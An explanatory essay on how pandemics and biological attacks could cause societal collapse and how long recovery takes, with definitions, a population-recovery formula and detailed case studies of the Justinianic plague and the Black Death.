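# Societal collapse from pandemics and biological weapons, and how long recovery takes

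## What counts as collapse, recovery and existential catastrophe

Researchers who study societal collapse from disease ask whether a population's economy and institutions would fail if disease killed a large share of its people, and for how long. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) treat natural outbreaks, laboratory escapes and biological weapons all as "global catastrophic biological risk". They warn that infection might cause only some of the deaths, because an epidemic that takes workers away from hospitals, farms and transport can also cause famine.

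Assessments of the Black Death differ partly because some concern the loss of nations and populations, while others concern the incomes of survivors. *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse* (Morris, 2017) quotes the Arab philosopher Ibn Khaldun, who lived through the plague and wrote in 1377 that it had "devastated nations and caused populations to vanish". By then, on Morris's figures, plague had killed between a third and a half of the people of Europe, the Middle East and China. Yet many economists now regard the consequences for Europe as anything but catastrophic. In a lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, Morris took up their argument that plague left more land for each worker and that ordinary people's incomes had doubled by 1450.

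### Collapse

Scholars disagree about what a society has to lose before it counts as collapsed. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose definition appears in *The risk of climate ruin*, defines collapse as the loss of "an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Signs of this loss include fewer social ranks, less specialised work and weaker central control. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, an essay from the University of British Columbia, rejects this definition because complexity and welfare don't always change together. For example, a hierarchy may disappear without anyone going hungry. The essay proposes a more practical test, under which a society collapses when it can no longer meet the basic needs of most of its people, including at least water, food and security.

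The practical test suits disease better, because Tainter's definition would count an epidemic that brought down a dynasty as a collapse even if harvests continued and most farmers might hardly notice. Collapse here means a large and lasting loss of a society's capacity to govern, produce and supply food, water and power, while many people survive. A high death toll alone does not qualify, nor does a blackout that engineers repair within a month.

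*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that any definition of collapse needs both a variable that declines and a threshold below which basic functions fail. There is no agreed threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to propose a number in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper about a different hazard. They ask anyone assessing a collapse to name the functions that matter, measure the loss, and say what would count as restoration. This advice is sensible and works best if followed before looking at the data, because almost any period of history will look like a collapse on some indicator.

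### Global catastrophe

"Global catastrophe" describes the scale of a disaster, but writers set very different thresholds for it. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the lowest, at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, as quoted in Michael Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. Jehn and colleagues require the death of at least 10% of the world's people within months to years. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "decimation" for the loss of 10% and "global catastrophe" for the loss of 25%, and both terms also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They concede that these figures are partly arbitrary, with 10% representing a loss that has precedents and 25% an unprecedented one.

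Covid-19 shows how much the choice of definition matters. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold, but it is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, about a fiftieth of what Jehn and colleagues require. Covid-19 was therefore a global catastrophe only under the looser definition, and meeting either definition does not imply that any society collapsed.

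### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. As Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains, losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts the possibilities into three types:

- **Extinction**, a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse**, in which humans survive but never regain civilisation.
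- **Unrecoverable dystopia**, in which civilisation continues but in a permanently terrible form.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord's example of the second type was a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. His example of the third was an inescapable totalitarian regime that enslaves the world.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses the difficulties of defining existential catastrophe as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe, and even that definition leaves out cases that seem about as bad. In one such case, humanity survives a pandemic in much smaller numbers and at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. How this outcome compares with extinction depends on what one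 thinks is owed to people who do not yet exist.

Greaves's example depends on the word "never". *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, states the condition explicitly, counting a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse that can be reversed is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Suppose that a pandemic kills 40% of the people in every country within two years. Power stations, refineries and fertiliser plants stop because they lack staff, and they stay shut because each needs the output of the others to restart. National governments break up. The survivors' grandchildren farm by hand and scavenge metal from the cities. After a century, a few regions are smelting iron and generating electricity again. Trade revives, and a little over two hundred years after the pandemic the world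 has as many people as before and most of its old industry. This collapse is global, lasts about eight generations and causes immense suffering. It is not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors' descendants can still achieve whatever humanity could have achieved without the pandemic, although they will achieve it later.

If the ending were changed so that no region ever got past hand farming, this history would be an existential catastrophe, but its first hundred years could be identical. Someone living in year 90 could not be sure which of the two histories they were in. Greaves raises the same difficulty with the example of a world dictatorship. An observer soon after the takeover might think it permanent but could not know. She favours defining existential catastrophe by expected value, so that an event qualifies if it makes the loss of most of the future's value likely enough.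 Sienicki and Sienicki keep to actual outcomes. In their view, a society's failure to recover by a given date shows only that the disruption has been long, and anyone who claims it is irreversible must explain why the society could not rebuild later.

That seems the right demand to make of any argument that a pandemic could end civilisation for good. Evidence of terrible damage, even damage lasting centuries, does not by itself show that civilisation would never recover.

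### Four measures of recovery

Recovery is the return of a stated measure to its level before the disaster. The measure needs to be stated because there are at least four options: population, total output, output per person, and institutions. Jehn and colleagues also allow a choice of baseline, either conditions before the event or the minimum that people need to survive. A society could reach that minimum while remaining far poorer than it was before the disaster.

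The first three measures are linked because total output equals population multiplied by output per person. Suppose a farming society of 100 people produces 100 units a year, and plague kills 40 people. The survivors abandon the worst fields, so output falls only to 75 units. Total output is down by a quarter, but output per person has risen from 1 unit to 1.25.

Something like this happened in England after the Black Death arrived in 1348. Total output fell sharply, but average living standards rose because output fell by less than population and the survivors had more land and capital each (Broadberry 2024, *The Size of the Medieval Economy*). Economists call such an economy Malthusian. Land is scarce and technology changes slowly, so income per person falls as population grows. Two of the measures therefore move in opposite directions during recovery, with living standards falling back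 as the population returns to its old size.

Output per person can also fall after a pandemic. In a hypothetical modern city of 100 people producing 100 units of output, 10 die and many of the rest stay at home, which makes the power supply unreliable and cuts output to 60. Output per person falls by a third, from 1 to 0.67, although the death toll is a quarter of the medieval one. Spare land does not help people whose work depends on electricity and on the work of thousands of strangers. A disease leaves its survivors richer if output falls by a smaller percentage than population, and poorer if it falls by a larger one. Medieval evidence alone cannot show which would happen in an industrial economy.

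Institutional recovery is hard to measure because no single number describes institutions. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) link the Black Death to the end of serfdom in western Europe, some loss of church authority and stronger states over the long run. Serfdom did not recover in the west, but few people would call that a failure. Anyone using this measure has to say which institution they mean and whether its loss did harm. They also find that the rise in income per person lasted only in some parts of Europe, so judgments about recovery can differ by region as well as by measure.

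### The arithmetic of population recovery

Population is the easiest of the four to calculate. If a share *d* of the people die, the fraction left is 1 − *d*. If the survivors' numbers then grow by *g* a year, after *t* years the population is (1 − *d*)(1 + *g*)^*t* times its old size. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives the recovery time:

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *d*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

The table gives the result in years.

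| Share who die | Growth of 0.25% a year | Growth of 0.5% a year | Growth of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 21 | 11 |
| 25% | 115 | 58 | 29 |
| 40% | 205 | 102 | 51 |
| 50% | 278 | 139 | 70 |
| 90% | 922 | 462 | 231 |

Recovery time depends as much on the growth rate as on the death toll. A society that loses half its people and then grows at 1% a year recovers sooner than one that loses a quarter and grows at 0.25%. Recovery time also rises steeply for the largest losses. At the same growth rate, a 90% loss takes four and a half times as long to recover from as a 40% loss, although it is only a little over twice as large.

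The formula fits one historical benchmark fairly well. The Black Death killed about 40% of Europeans, and cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average, according to Koyama, Jedwab and Johnson in *Pandemics, Places, and Populations*. That implies average growth of at least about 0.25% a year. City populations can overstate recovery, though, because migrants can refill cities while the countryside is still half empty. England as a whole remained below its pre-plague population until at least 1600, according to the online magazine Medieval Histories.

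Recovery was delayed mainly because plague kept returning, whereas the formula assumes a single epidemic. The historian David Routt, in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, counts thirty plague years in England between 1351 and 1485, including local outbreaks. He thinks Europe might have regained its numbers in a generation or two had the first epidemic been the only one. That looks optimistic, since replacing a 40% loss in fifty years takes growth of about 1% a year. But he is right that repeated outbreaks matter. A population growing at 0.5% a year adds about 10.5% in twenty years. If an outbreak then kills 10%, slightly fewer people are alive than at the start, and the population can't recover while this pattern continues.

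### From a disease to a death toll

The *d* in the formula is population mortality, the share of a whole population that dies. News reports during an outbreak more often give the case fatality rate, the share of identified cases that end in death. The two can be very different. A disease that kills half of its identified cases but infects only one person in a thousand has a population mortality of at most 0.05%. One that kills 2% of the people it infects, and infects half the population, kills 1% of the population, at least twenty times as many people. The case fatality rate can also misstate how deadly an infection is. It is too high when mild cases go uncounted, and too low early in an outbreak, when some of the patients who will die are still alive.

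Transmissibility is how readily a disease passes from person to person. Epidemiologists usually express it as the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Transmissibility affects an epidemic's speed as well as its final size, and speed matters a great deal for collapse. A waterworks that can cope with losing a tenth of its staff over three years may not cope with losing them over three weeks. An extreme pandemic is one that is far more transmissible and far more lethal than Covid-19.

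None of these quantities depends on whether the outbreak was intended, but a deliberate outbreak could take a different course. A natural epidemic usually starts in one place and spreads outwards, so other regions have some warning and can send help for a while. An attack could begin in several places at once, which might leave little warning and few unaffected regions to help. An attacker could also strike again during the recovery and keep the population low, as repeated outbreaks of plague did in the century after 1348. And an attack might come in the middle of a war, when governments have already committed their hospitals, transport and money to the fighting and have little reason to trust what the other side tells them about the disease.

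## The plague of Justinian, 541 to about 750

An earlier plague pandemic, eight centuries before the Black Death, also came in repeated waves. Written sources first record it in 541 at Pelusium, a port in Egypt, and within about three years it had spread around the Mediterranean. Historians name it after Justinian, who ruled the eastern Roman Empire from Constantinople, now Istanbul, between 527 and 565. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague* counts 14 to 21 further waves, the last ending in 750 or 767.

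Some scholars think the plague killed up to half of the empire's people and helped end the ancient world, while others doubt that it changed much beyond the cities it struck. Both groups work from largely the same evidence, so their dispute is a useful case for asking how to tell whether a disease caused a collapse.

### The empire before and after

In 541 the eastern empire was expanding. Justinian's armies had taken North Africa from the Vandals and were fighting the Ostrogoths for Italy, and war with Persia had resumed the year before. He was also building on a large scale. All of this depended on taxes, and much of the revenue came from farmland in Egypt and Syria.

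Justinian's empire kept expanding after the plague arrived. His generals finished the conquest of most of Italy in the 550s and took part of southern Spain. Its major losses came later. Lombards invaded Italy in 568, Slavs and Avars overran much of the Balkans, and a war with Persia from 602 to 628 exhausted both empires. Arab armies then conquered Syria, Palestine and Egypt by the early 640s, and North Africa by about 700. The empire kept Constantinople, Anatolia and scattered territory in the Balkans and Italy. Emperors ruled from the capital, with one long interruption, until 1453.

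### A great shock or a small one

Historians who believe the death toll was very high are called "maximalists". According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, they estimate that the plague killed a quarter to a half of the eastern empire's population, or 15 to 100 million people, within a few years. These two ranges are hard to reconcile. A lower estimate by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, given in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, is that the first wave killed 5.6 million people, or 20% of the empire. That implies a population of about 28 million, half of which is only 14 million. The larger totals must therefore include many people outside the empire or assume that it was far more populous. Muehlhauser applied a death rate estimated for Constantinople to the whole empire, although a crowded capital with a busy port may have suffered more than most places.

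Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* (2017) is the best-known recent statement of the maximalist case. Merle Eisenberg, one of Harper's main opponents, writes in *Naturalists, Catastrophic Pandemics, and the End of Rome* (2021) that the book explains Rome's end by climate and, above all, disease, though Harper denies that they made it inevitable. Yet the reading list for *The Justinianic Plague* (2020), an episode of the Infectious Historians podcast that Eisenberg hosts with Lee Mordechai, calls the book "the best traditional analysis".

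*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* summarises the historians Mischa Meier and Peter Sarris's account of how plague could have weakened the state. In their account, a smaller labour force grew less food, which led to shortages and famine. Fewer taxpayers meant less revenue, and the resulting cuts brought on a military crisis. In the longer run, however, real wages and income per person rose, as expected in a Malthusian economy. If this account is right, the government grew poorer while many surviving labourers grew richer, and historians' judgement of the aftermath would depend on which of the two left better records.

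The main challenge to high death estimates is *The Justinianic Plague: An Inconsequential Pandemic?* by Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019). They reasoned that if plague had killed a third or more of the population, several independent kinds of evidence should show a break at about 541, but they found no such break. They accept that some places, including Constantinople, may have lost many people, but they see no more basis for estimating that 50% of the population died than for estimating 0.1%.

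That comparison is a reasonable statement of ignorance. A later summary, *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* (Mordechai 2020), goes further and calls any demographic effects "inconsequential". But evidence too poor to distinguish 50% from 0.1% cannot establish that the true figure was small. The stronger conclusion holds only if a large loss would have shown up in the datasets, so each of them needs checking for that.

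### Chronicles and laws

Chronicles are good evidence of what the disease was and how it looked to people who lived through it. *Life and Afterlife of the First Plague Pandemic* finds some eyewitness descriptions of the symptoms convincingly precise. *The Plague of Justinian may not have that devastating, researchers suggest* (2019) quotes the historian Procopius, who saw the epidemic in Constantinople and wrote that "many houses became completely destitute of human inhabitants". His account is credible evidence about the capital, but no one was counting deaths in the villages of Anatolia.

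Mordechai and colleagues tried to measure how much attention ancient writers paid to plague. They counted the words about plague in each text from a near-comprehensive catalogue of outbreaks, covering eighteen waves, and graded each description of symptoms. Most of the passages were short and mentioned few symptoms or none. The researchers found hardly any evidence for the waves of the seventh and early eighth centuries, and most surviving works from the better-documented periods never mention plague.

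Sarris replied in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). According to a University of Cambridge summary, he objects that word counts ignore what kind of book an author was writing. Procopius interrupted his military history to describe the plague, and Sarris considers that more significant than how many words he wrote about it. Sarris's argument is the stronger one, because the plague's absence from a saint's life or a theological tract is weak evidence about mortality. The sources barely mention the later waves, however, and this is a bigger problem for the maximalists because it leaves them with little direct evidence for repeated depopulation.

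Sarris's best evidence comes from Justinian's laws. In March 542 the emperor issued one to support the banking business, amid what he called the "encircling presence of death". In 544 he tried to control wages and prices, complaining that workers had "turned to avarice" after the plague. Heavy mortality should produce a labour shortage, and Justinian himself connected the two. However, the law of 544 does not give a death rate or show that labour was scarce everywhere, since a bad epidemic in the capital and a few other cities could have prompted it.

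The content of Justinian's laws is more useful evidence of the plague's effects than their number. Mordechai and colleagues used the number of laws as an indicator of government activity, and Sarris points to a steep fall between 546 and Justinian's death in 565. But that fall may have other causes, since Justinian had finished his codification of Roman law in 534, and Tribonian, the jurist who directed it, died in the early 540s. A crisis can also increase legislation for a time, as Sarris argues the plague did between 542 and 545.

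### Coins, papyri and inscriptions

Archaeologists find about as many coins in use after 541 as before, which Mordechai takes as a sign that economic activity held up. However, coins struck before the plague could circulate among the survivors for decades. Sarris looks at the weight of coins instead. The government issued some lighter gold coins, the first such reduction since it introduced that currency in the fourth century, and it cut the weight of Constantinople's heavy copper coins at about the time of the banking law. Lighter coins let a treasury make more payments from the same metal, so they are good evidence that the government was short of money. But the plague wasn't the only possible cause, since Justinian was also paying for wars in Italy and against Persia at the time.

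The number of surviving papyri from Egypt, which are administrative and private documents, also shows no break. This is better evidence against a collapse of government than against high mortality. Tax receipts and contracts require working offices and people who expect others to honour agreements, and both the offices and that trust could continue after many deaths. Deaths also create paperwork, because survivors have to settle inheritances and find new tenants.

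Counting all inscriptions together can hide a disaster, because building dedications may fall when donors have less money while gravestones rise when more people die. Mordechai and Eisenberg's own survey, *The Justinianic Plague: an interdisciplinary review* (2019), reports that among dated Greek epitaphs from Palestine and Arabia, sixteen record deaths in 541, twice as many as in any other year between 300 and 699. The timing suggests plague, but sixteen gravestones are very few, and estimating a mortality rate from them requires knowing how many people lived there and what share of them could afford a stone.

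Eisenberg concedes much of this, saying that large ancient datasets depend on what happened to survive, how scholars interpreted it and whether anyone put it online. But he argues that other historians had already cited these kinds of sources as proof of a catastrophe, and that he and his colleagues were testing that claim. This defence is fair, because anyone who thinks papyri are too patchy to rule out a very high death toll can't use them to prove one either.

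Meier also replied to the 2019 paper. *Quantitative Analysis and Plagued Assumptions* (2020) answered him, and when he responded again, several of the same scholars replied in *Doing history* (Newfield, Izdebski and Kay). They say Meier accused them of holding that historians must work and publish as they do, which they deny. Historians have also argued about each other's motives. Eisenberg thinks that AIDS, Ebola and climate change made historians too ready to see disease behind the end of Rome, and Sarris thinks that some of his colleagues are hostile to any explanation from outside human society. Even if both are right, that does not settle how many people died. In *One Plague for Another?* (2022), Newfield writes that "things have gotten ugly and no resolution is in sight".

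### Pollen and burials

Pollen settles in lakebeds, and the amount of cereal pollen in each layer indicates how much grain people grew nearby. Mordechai and colleagues found no change in cereal pollen at the time of the plague and concluded that farming had continued. This is evidence against wholesale abandonment of the land around those lakes. Moderate losses are harder to rule out, because survivors can keep the best fields in use after many deaths, and sediment layers are dated less exactly than documents.

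The sceptics' best answer is that the Black Death significantly affected the landscape of western Eurasia and North Africa, so a loss on that scale can leave traces. On this evidence, an empire-wide death toll of 40% or 50% in the sixth century looks unlikely, but 10% or 15% looks plausible.

Mordechai and colleagues counted graves that held more than one person. These began to increase well before 541, so plague cannot have started the trend, though it may have added to it. A shared grave may also hold a family or people killed in a raid. Until recently, the maximalists also lacked evidence from plague pits. Archaeologists had found many from the fourteenth century and later, but none in the eastern Mediterranean that they could tie to the first pandemic.

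### Ancient DNA and the grave at Jerash

DNA from teeth has established that the disease was caused by *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that also caused the Black Death. *Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification* (Keller, Spyrou and colleagues, 2019) added to finds from Germany, France, Spain and England. The English finds come from Edix Hill, a rural Anglo-Saxon cemetery in Cambridgeshire where many of the dead had been infected. Sarris uses the site to argue that plague reached remote places as well as cities, and perhaps reached England before its first recorded appearance in Egypt. If so, a gap in the chronicles is poor evidence that plague was absent.

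The presence of the pathogen does not show that a great many people died. Hendrik Poinar, a geneticist and co-author of the 2019 paper, says in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn't that bad, say researchers* (2019) that "the presence of the pathogen does not in itself mean catastrophe". Mordechai and Eisenberg report in *Plague, Paleogenetics* that the historian Kristina Sessa has made a similar objection. She does not expect ancient DNA to answer demographic questions in the foreseeable future.

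*Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) reports the first plague genomes from the eastern Mediterranean. They come from a mass grave of about 150 adults and 80 children in the hippodrome, or chariot-racing arena, at Jerash in Jordan. The team sequenced eight teeth from five people and found plague in all five. The genomes were nearly identical, which points to a single outbreak. *Plague DNA Found in 1,500-Year-Old Mass Grave* (The Analytical Scientist, 2025) describes a second genomic study from the same year, on how plague spread and persisted across Eurasia.

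A further paper on Jerash, published in 2026, found that people buried at least 230 bodies on top of one another within days, according to The Past's *Pestilence and population shifts*. Rays Jiang, who led the study, told Michigan Public (2026) that there was "no ceremony" and there were no grave goods. The victims came from varied backgrounds. The historian Nükhet Varlik suggests in Smithsonian Magazine's *Dead Bodies Filled a Mass Grave When the First Pandemic Struck* that immigrants who had come to the city for work were among the most vulnerable.

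The grave is strong evidence that many people died within a few days in one city, and a lack of such graves in the east can no longer be used as an argument. It is weaker evidence of the overall death toll. The burials would amount to 2.3% of a city of 10,000 people, but there may have been other graves, and the city's population can't be worked out from one grave. The date is also uncertain. Adapa and colleagues place the grave between about 550 and 660, which would mean the victims died in a later wave than the outbreak Procopius saw.

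Adapa and colleagues also suggest that turning such a prominent building into a cemetery marked a "tipping point" for the city. This is doubtful, because by their own chronology the races had stopped more than two centuries earlier and potters had since moved into the rooms under the seats. Jerash therefore lost some workshops rather than an active racing venue. Almost everything found there is consistent with the view of Mordechai and colleagues, who expect severe local outbreaks but no uniform catastrophe.

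### War, cold and taxes

Even if historians agreed on the death toll, they would still have to work out what caused the empire's later losses, because several shocks arrived almost together. Large volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540 helped bring on a cold period, the Late Antique Little Ice Age. The war in Italy began in 535, the Persian war resumed in 540, and plague came in 541. A comparison of the 530s with the 550s therefore measures the combined effect of all these shocks.

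The proposed mechanisms also overlap. According to Eisenberg, climate historians have assumed that cold reduces harvests, smaller harvests reduce the population, and a smaller population pays less tax, which weakens the state. Meier and Sarris propose the same sequence for plague, starting with the fall in population. War also kills taxpayers and ruins crops, and it forces the government to spend more. An empty treasury in 560 is therefore consistent with all three explanations.

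Historians cannot always divide the blame for the crisis between plague and war. Suppose that the empire could have paid for its wars with a full population, or survived the plague in peacetime, but could not manage both. Plague and war would then each be necessary for the crisis, and it would make no sense to assign a percentage of it to either. A better question is whether the crisis would have happened without the plague.

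Comparing regions could help to show whether plague, war or cold mattered most. If it was plague, places that it struck but armies never reached should have declined more than places that suffered only the cold. Mordechai and colleagues recommend local studies for much the same reason, in areas where several kinds of evidence survive. But it is hard to be certain that plague missed a region, as Edix Hill shows.

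By the formula for population recovery, a society that loses 20% of its people and then grows at 0.25% a year regains its numbers in about 90 years. On Muehlhauser's estimate of the toll, the empire would therefore have recovered from the first outbreak by the early 630s, and that outbreak alone would not have left it short of people when it lost Syria and Egypt to the Arabs soon afterwards. A maximalist has to assume a higher toll, slower growth or serious damage from the later waves, which have the thinnest evidence. Plague also struck Persia and killed many soldiers in the Arab army in Palestine in 638 and 639, so it cannot by itself explain who won.

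### Whether the empire collapsed

The Eastern Roman Empire did not collapse under Justinian. His government still taxed, made laws and conquered territory after 541. The losses of the seventh century are harder to judge, because the state shrank to a fraction of its former size and many of its remaining cities shrank too. But Egypt and Syria still produced food and had governments, under new rulers, after they stopped paying taxes to Constantinople. An empire can lose most of its revenue without society in its former provinces collapsing.

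Sarris warns against judging a pandemic mainly by whether societies collapsed, and adds that the state's resilience does not mean the challenge wasn't real. Neither the empire's survival nor its later defeats prove how many people died. The maximalists' figures make the case more reassuring in one respect, because if plague killed a third of the empire's people, an agrarian state kept fighting and collecting taxes through a loss of that size. If plague killed 2%, the empire's survival is much weaker evidence of what such a state could withstand.

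## The Black Death in Europe and Egypt

Historians disagree much less about the death toll of the Black Death than about that of Justinian's plague. The disease reached Messina in Sicily in October 1347, on Genoese ships from the Crimea, and had crossed most of Europe by 1352. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama's survey of its economic effects puts the deaths at about 40% of Europe's population. Recent estimates range from 40% to 60%, and some older ones were lower. O Grada (2015) warns that historians have very little solid data, and cites the medievalist John Hatcher, who thought 30 to 45% the most judicious estimate for the first outbreak. Death rates varied widely by region, from 20 to 35% in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal to about 50% in Italy and 55% in England.

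Plague killed people but left buildings, tools, livestock and fields intact, and no government sent aid, so it is easier than in most disasters to see what a loss of population does by itself. England and Egypt were both farming societies that lost a large share of their people to the same disease, but the aftermath was very different in each.

### The first years

The plague caused immediate disorder. Crops went unharvested, builders stopped work, trade broke down, food ran short, and prices rose. Edward III of England called off the Parliament due to meet in January 1349. Clergy died at a slightly higher rate than the general population, and chroniclers in the 1360s still described English churches as empty for lack of priests. Bands of flagellants marched from town to town, whipping themselves to atone for the sins they blamed for the plague, and the Church could not control them.

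Many Christians blamed Jews instead. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities just before the plague, and mobs or authorities killed or expelled about half of those communities. Jedwab and colleagues report in their survey that persecution was less likely in cities where more people died, especially where Jews worked as moneylenders or traders. They argue that a city short of people could less easily do without its Jewish residents.

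The survey's figures for wages, prices and income in the first two years suggest how far ordinary economic life broke down.

| Region | Real wages | Consumer prices | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Down about 20% | Up 27% | Down 6% in the first year |
| Spain | Down 9% | Rose rapidly | Down 3.3% |
| Northern Italy | In Florence, up 87% for unskilled and 27% for skilled workers | Up 19% | Down about 1.5% |

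Income per person fell in all three places, although there was far more land per survivor. The extra land did not help people who could not find seed, buyers or harvest workers. Urban wages in Florence rose anyway because the city allowed it, but it held down the pay of farm labourers, who also faced the higher prices.

### More land for each survivor

Once markets were working again, the Malthusian mechanism could take effect. Suppose a farming district has a fixed area of land, and its output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 2/3. The exponent is below 1 because each additional worker gets worse land or a smaller plot, and so adds less output than the one before. If 100 workers produce 100 units and 40 of them die, total output falls to 100 × 0.6^(2/3), or about 71 units, but output per worker rises by 19%, from 1 unit to about 1.19.

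| Workers | Total output | Output per worker | Rent on all the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 33 |
| 60 | 71 | 1.19 | 24 |
| 80 | 86 | 1.08 | 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 33 |

The last column shows the outcome if landlords and workers bargain freely, in which case a third of output goes to landlords and the rest to workers. Rent then falls by 29% and the wage rises by 19%, so the epidemic moves income from landlords to workers. This gain disappears as the population grows back (bottom two rows).

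How much income per person rises after a population loss depends mainly on land's share of output. In their survey, Jedwab and colleagues calculate that for a 40% loss of population to raise income per person by half, the share of land and natural resources would have had to be 75 to 80%. The result hardly changes with how easily farmers could substitute labour for land. A share that high seems unlikely even for the fourteenth century, so if incomes did rise by half or more, something besides spare land must have contributed.

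### Wages and incomes after 1350

English real wages rose strongly in the later fourteenth century and peaked in the middle of the fifteenth. But according to *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), they did not regain their pre-plague level until the 1380s, so many of the people who survived 1348 saw no gain for most of their working lives.

Income per person in England rose much less than wages did. One reason may be that labourers worked fewer days. Before the plague, 20 to 27 holidays a year fell on days other than Sundays, and by the mid-fifteenth century there were about 40. The historian Ian Blanchard estimates that the peasant's working year shrank from 264 days to between 200 and 210. If the daily wage rose by 50% and the working year fell to 205 days, annual earnings would rise by only 16%, close to the 19% in the worked example. Some of the lost time may have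 been welcome leisure, though Hatcher doubts it because he thinks labourers could not find regular work at the high daily rates in the records. The wage series also come from large building projects and big farms, where few people worked.

Another reason is that a smaller population means a smaller market. Economists call growth through trade and specialisation "Smithian", after Adam Smith. A town that loses 40% of its customers may not have enough business for a specialist dyer or a weekly cloth market, and everyone who relied on them then becomes a little less productive. English trade, especially in wool, declined after the plague. In Spain the loss of trade seems to have outweighed the benefit of more land per person. Spain was already short of people, so land was not what limited its output, and both wages and income per person fell sharply until the end of the century. The Malthusian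 account therefore fits northern Italy well, England partly and Spain badly. However, the Italian income estimates are partly derived from wages, which makes the income and wage series more likely to agree.

### Recurring plague

Plague returned often enough to cancel out the population growth between outbreaks. Without these recurrences, high wages should have restored the population within a few generations by letting people marry earlier and feed more children. Most later outbreaks struck only a few cities at a time and killed a smaller share of people than the first, but some were severe. Alfani and Murphy (2017), in *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World*, estimate that the plague of 1623 to 1632 killed 30 to 35% of the population of northern Italy.

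The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth add that prosperity may have slowed the population's recovery. Better-paid survivors bought more manufactured goods, which drew workers into towns so unhealthy that deaths usually exceeded births. Landowners short of labour also converted ploughland to sheep pasture. Herding and dairying offered women paid work, which gave them a reason to marry later. In this period, every two years of delay meant about one fewer child. Some historians dispute how much later marriage mattered, since it was just as common in parts of central Europe that stagnated.

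Europe's population as a whole had returned to its earlier level by about 1600. Wages stayed high for so long partly because this recovery was slow. In the worked example, the gain in income falls by more than half once the population is back to 80, so the prosperity of English labourers in 1450 depended on later plague deaths, many of them children, having kept the population low.

### Why some cities refilled

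Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama studied whether cities that lost more people suffered lasting damage. They used a compilation of mortality data for 274 localities in 16 countries. Of these, 177 had a percentage estimate. Another 49 had only a chronicler's description, which the researchers converted to a number, counting a "spared" city as 5% dead and a "decimated" one as 80%. They estimated the remaining 48 from deaths among clergy or from the share of inhabitants who had died or fled. They then matched the mortality figures to population estimates for 165 cities, which held 60% of western Europe's urban population in 1300.

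Such a study can mislead if the cities with the deadliest outbreaks were already different from the others. If plague killed more people in busy ports, and ports were going to grow faster anyway, researchers would mistake the advantage of being a port for recovery from plague. Jedwab and colleagues found no relation between mortality and a city's size or access to markets. Venice lost about 60% of its people and Milan 15%, and London's death rate was almost 20 percentage points higher than that of Paris. The badly hit cities also had not been growing faster or slower than others before 1300.

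They also used three instrumental variables, which are factors that affected how many people died but should not have affected later growth in any other way. These isolate the part of mortality that was due to chance. The first was the date plague arrived, because it killed fewer people as it went on. Cities infected a year after Messina's first cases lost, on average, 13 percentage points less of their population than those infected after a month. The second was distance from Messina, after allowing for distance from other cities in general. Plague happened to enter Europe there, but could as easily have entered through Vienna or the Baltic. The third was the month deaths peaked, because fleas are most active in summer.

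All the methods gave similar results for the first century. A city where mortality was 10 percentage points higher grew by 8.7 percentage points less between 1300 and 1400, so it had recovered almost none of the loss. Between 1300 and 1500, the gap was 2.8 points. By 1600, the badly hit cities had grown slightly more than the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. On average, cities recovered within two centuries.

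The long-run result is less certain than the short-run one. It cannot be distinguished from zero, but the true effect could still be moderate. With distance from Messina as the instrument, the estimate for 1600 is a shortfall of 6.8 points for each 10 points of mortality, though this is also imprecise. The population data are rough too, with one figure per century for most cities. The study has Florence recovering within 30 years, but the same economists write in their survey that it took many centuries.

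Much of the recovery came from migration. Venice reportedly regained its population in about 25 years. After a loss of 60%, that requires growth of 3.7% a year, which no medieval city could have achieved through births. York admitted nearly five times as many new freemen, or full citizens, in the plague year as before. The newcomers came from villages, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. Deserted villages mostly lay more than 10 kilometres from a city and were more common in counties where fewer people had died. People left these places for the better land and better-paid work available where plague had killed more.

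Individual cities differed widely from the average. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague and 3,000 in 1377, and it never recovered, while Hamburg and Liège overtook many larger places. Geography and earlier investments, such as roads, explain much of the difference. Among cities with similar death rates, those on the coast or in the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading towns, recovered soonest. Being where Roman or medieval roads crossed also helped. Good soil for potatoes began to matter only in the seventeenth century, when Europeans were growing them widely. That timing is some evidence that these advantages did affect recovery, although 165 cities is a small sample for an analysis with 23 variables.

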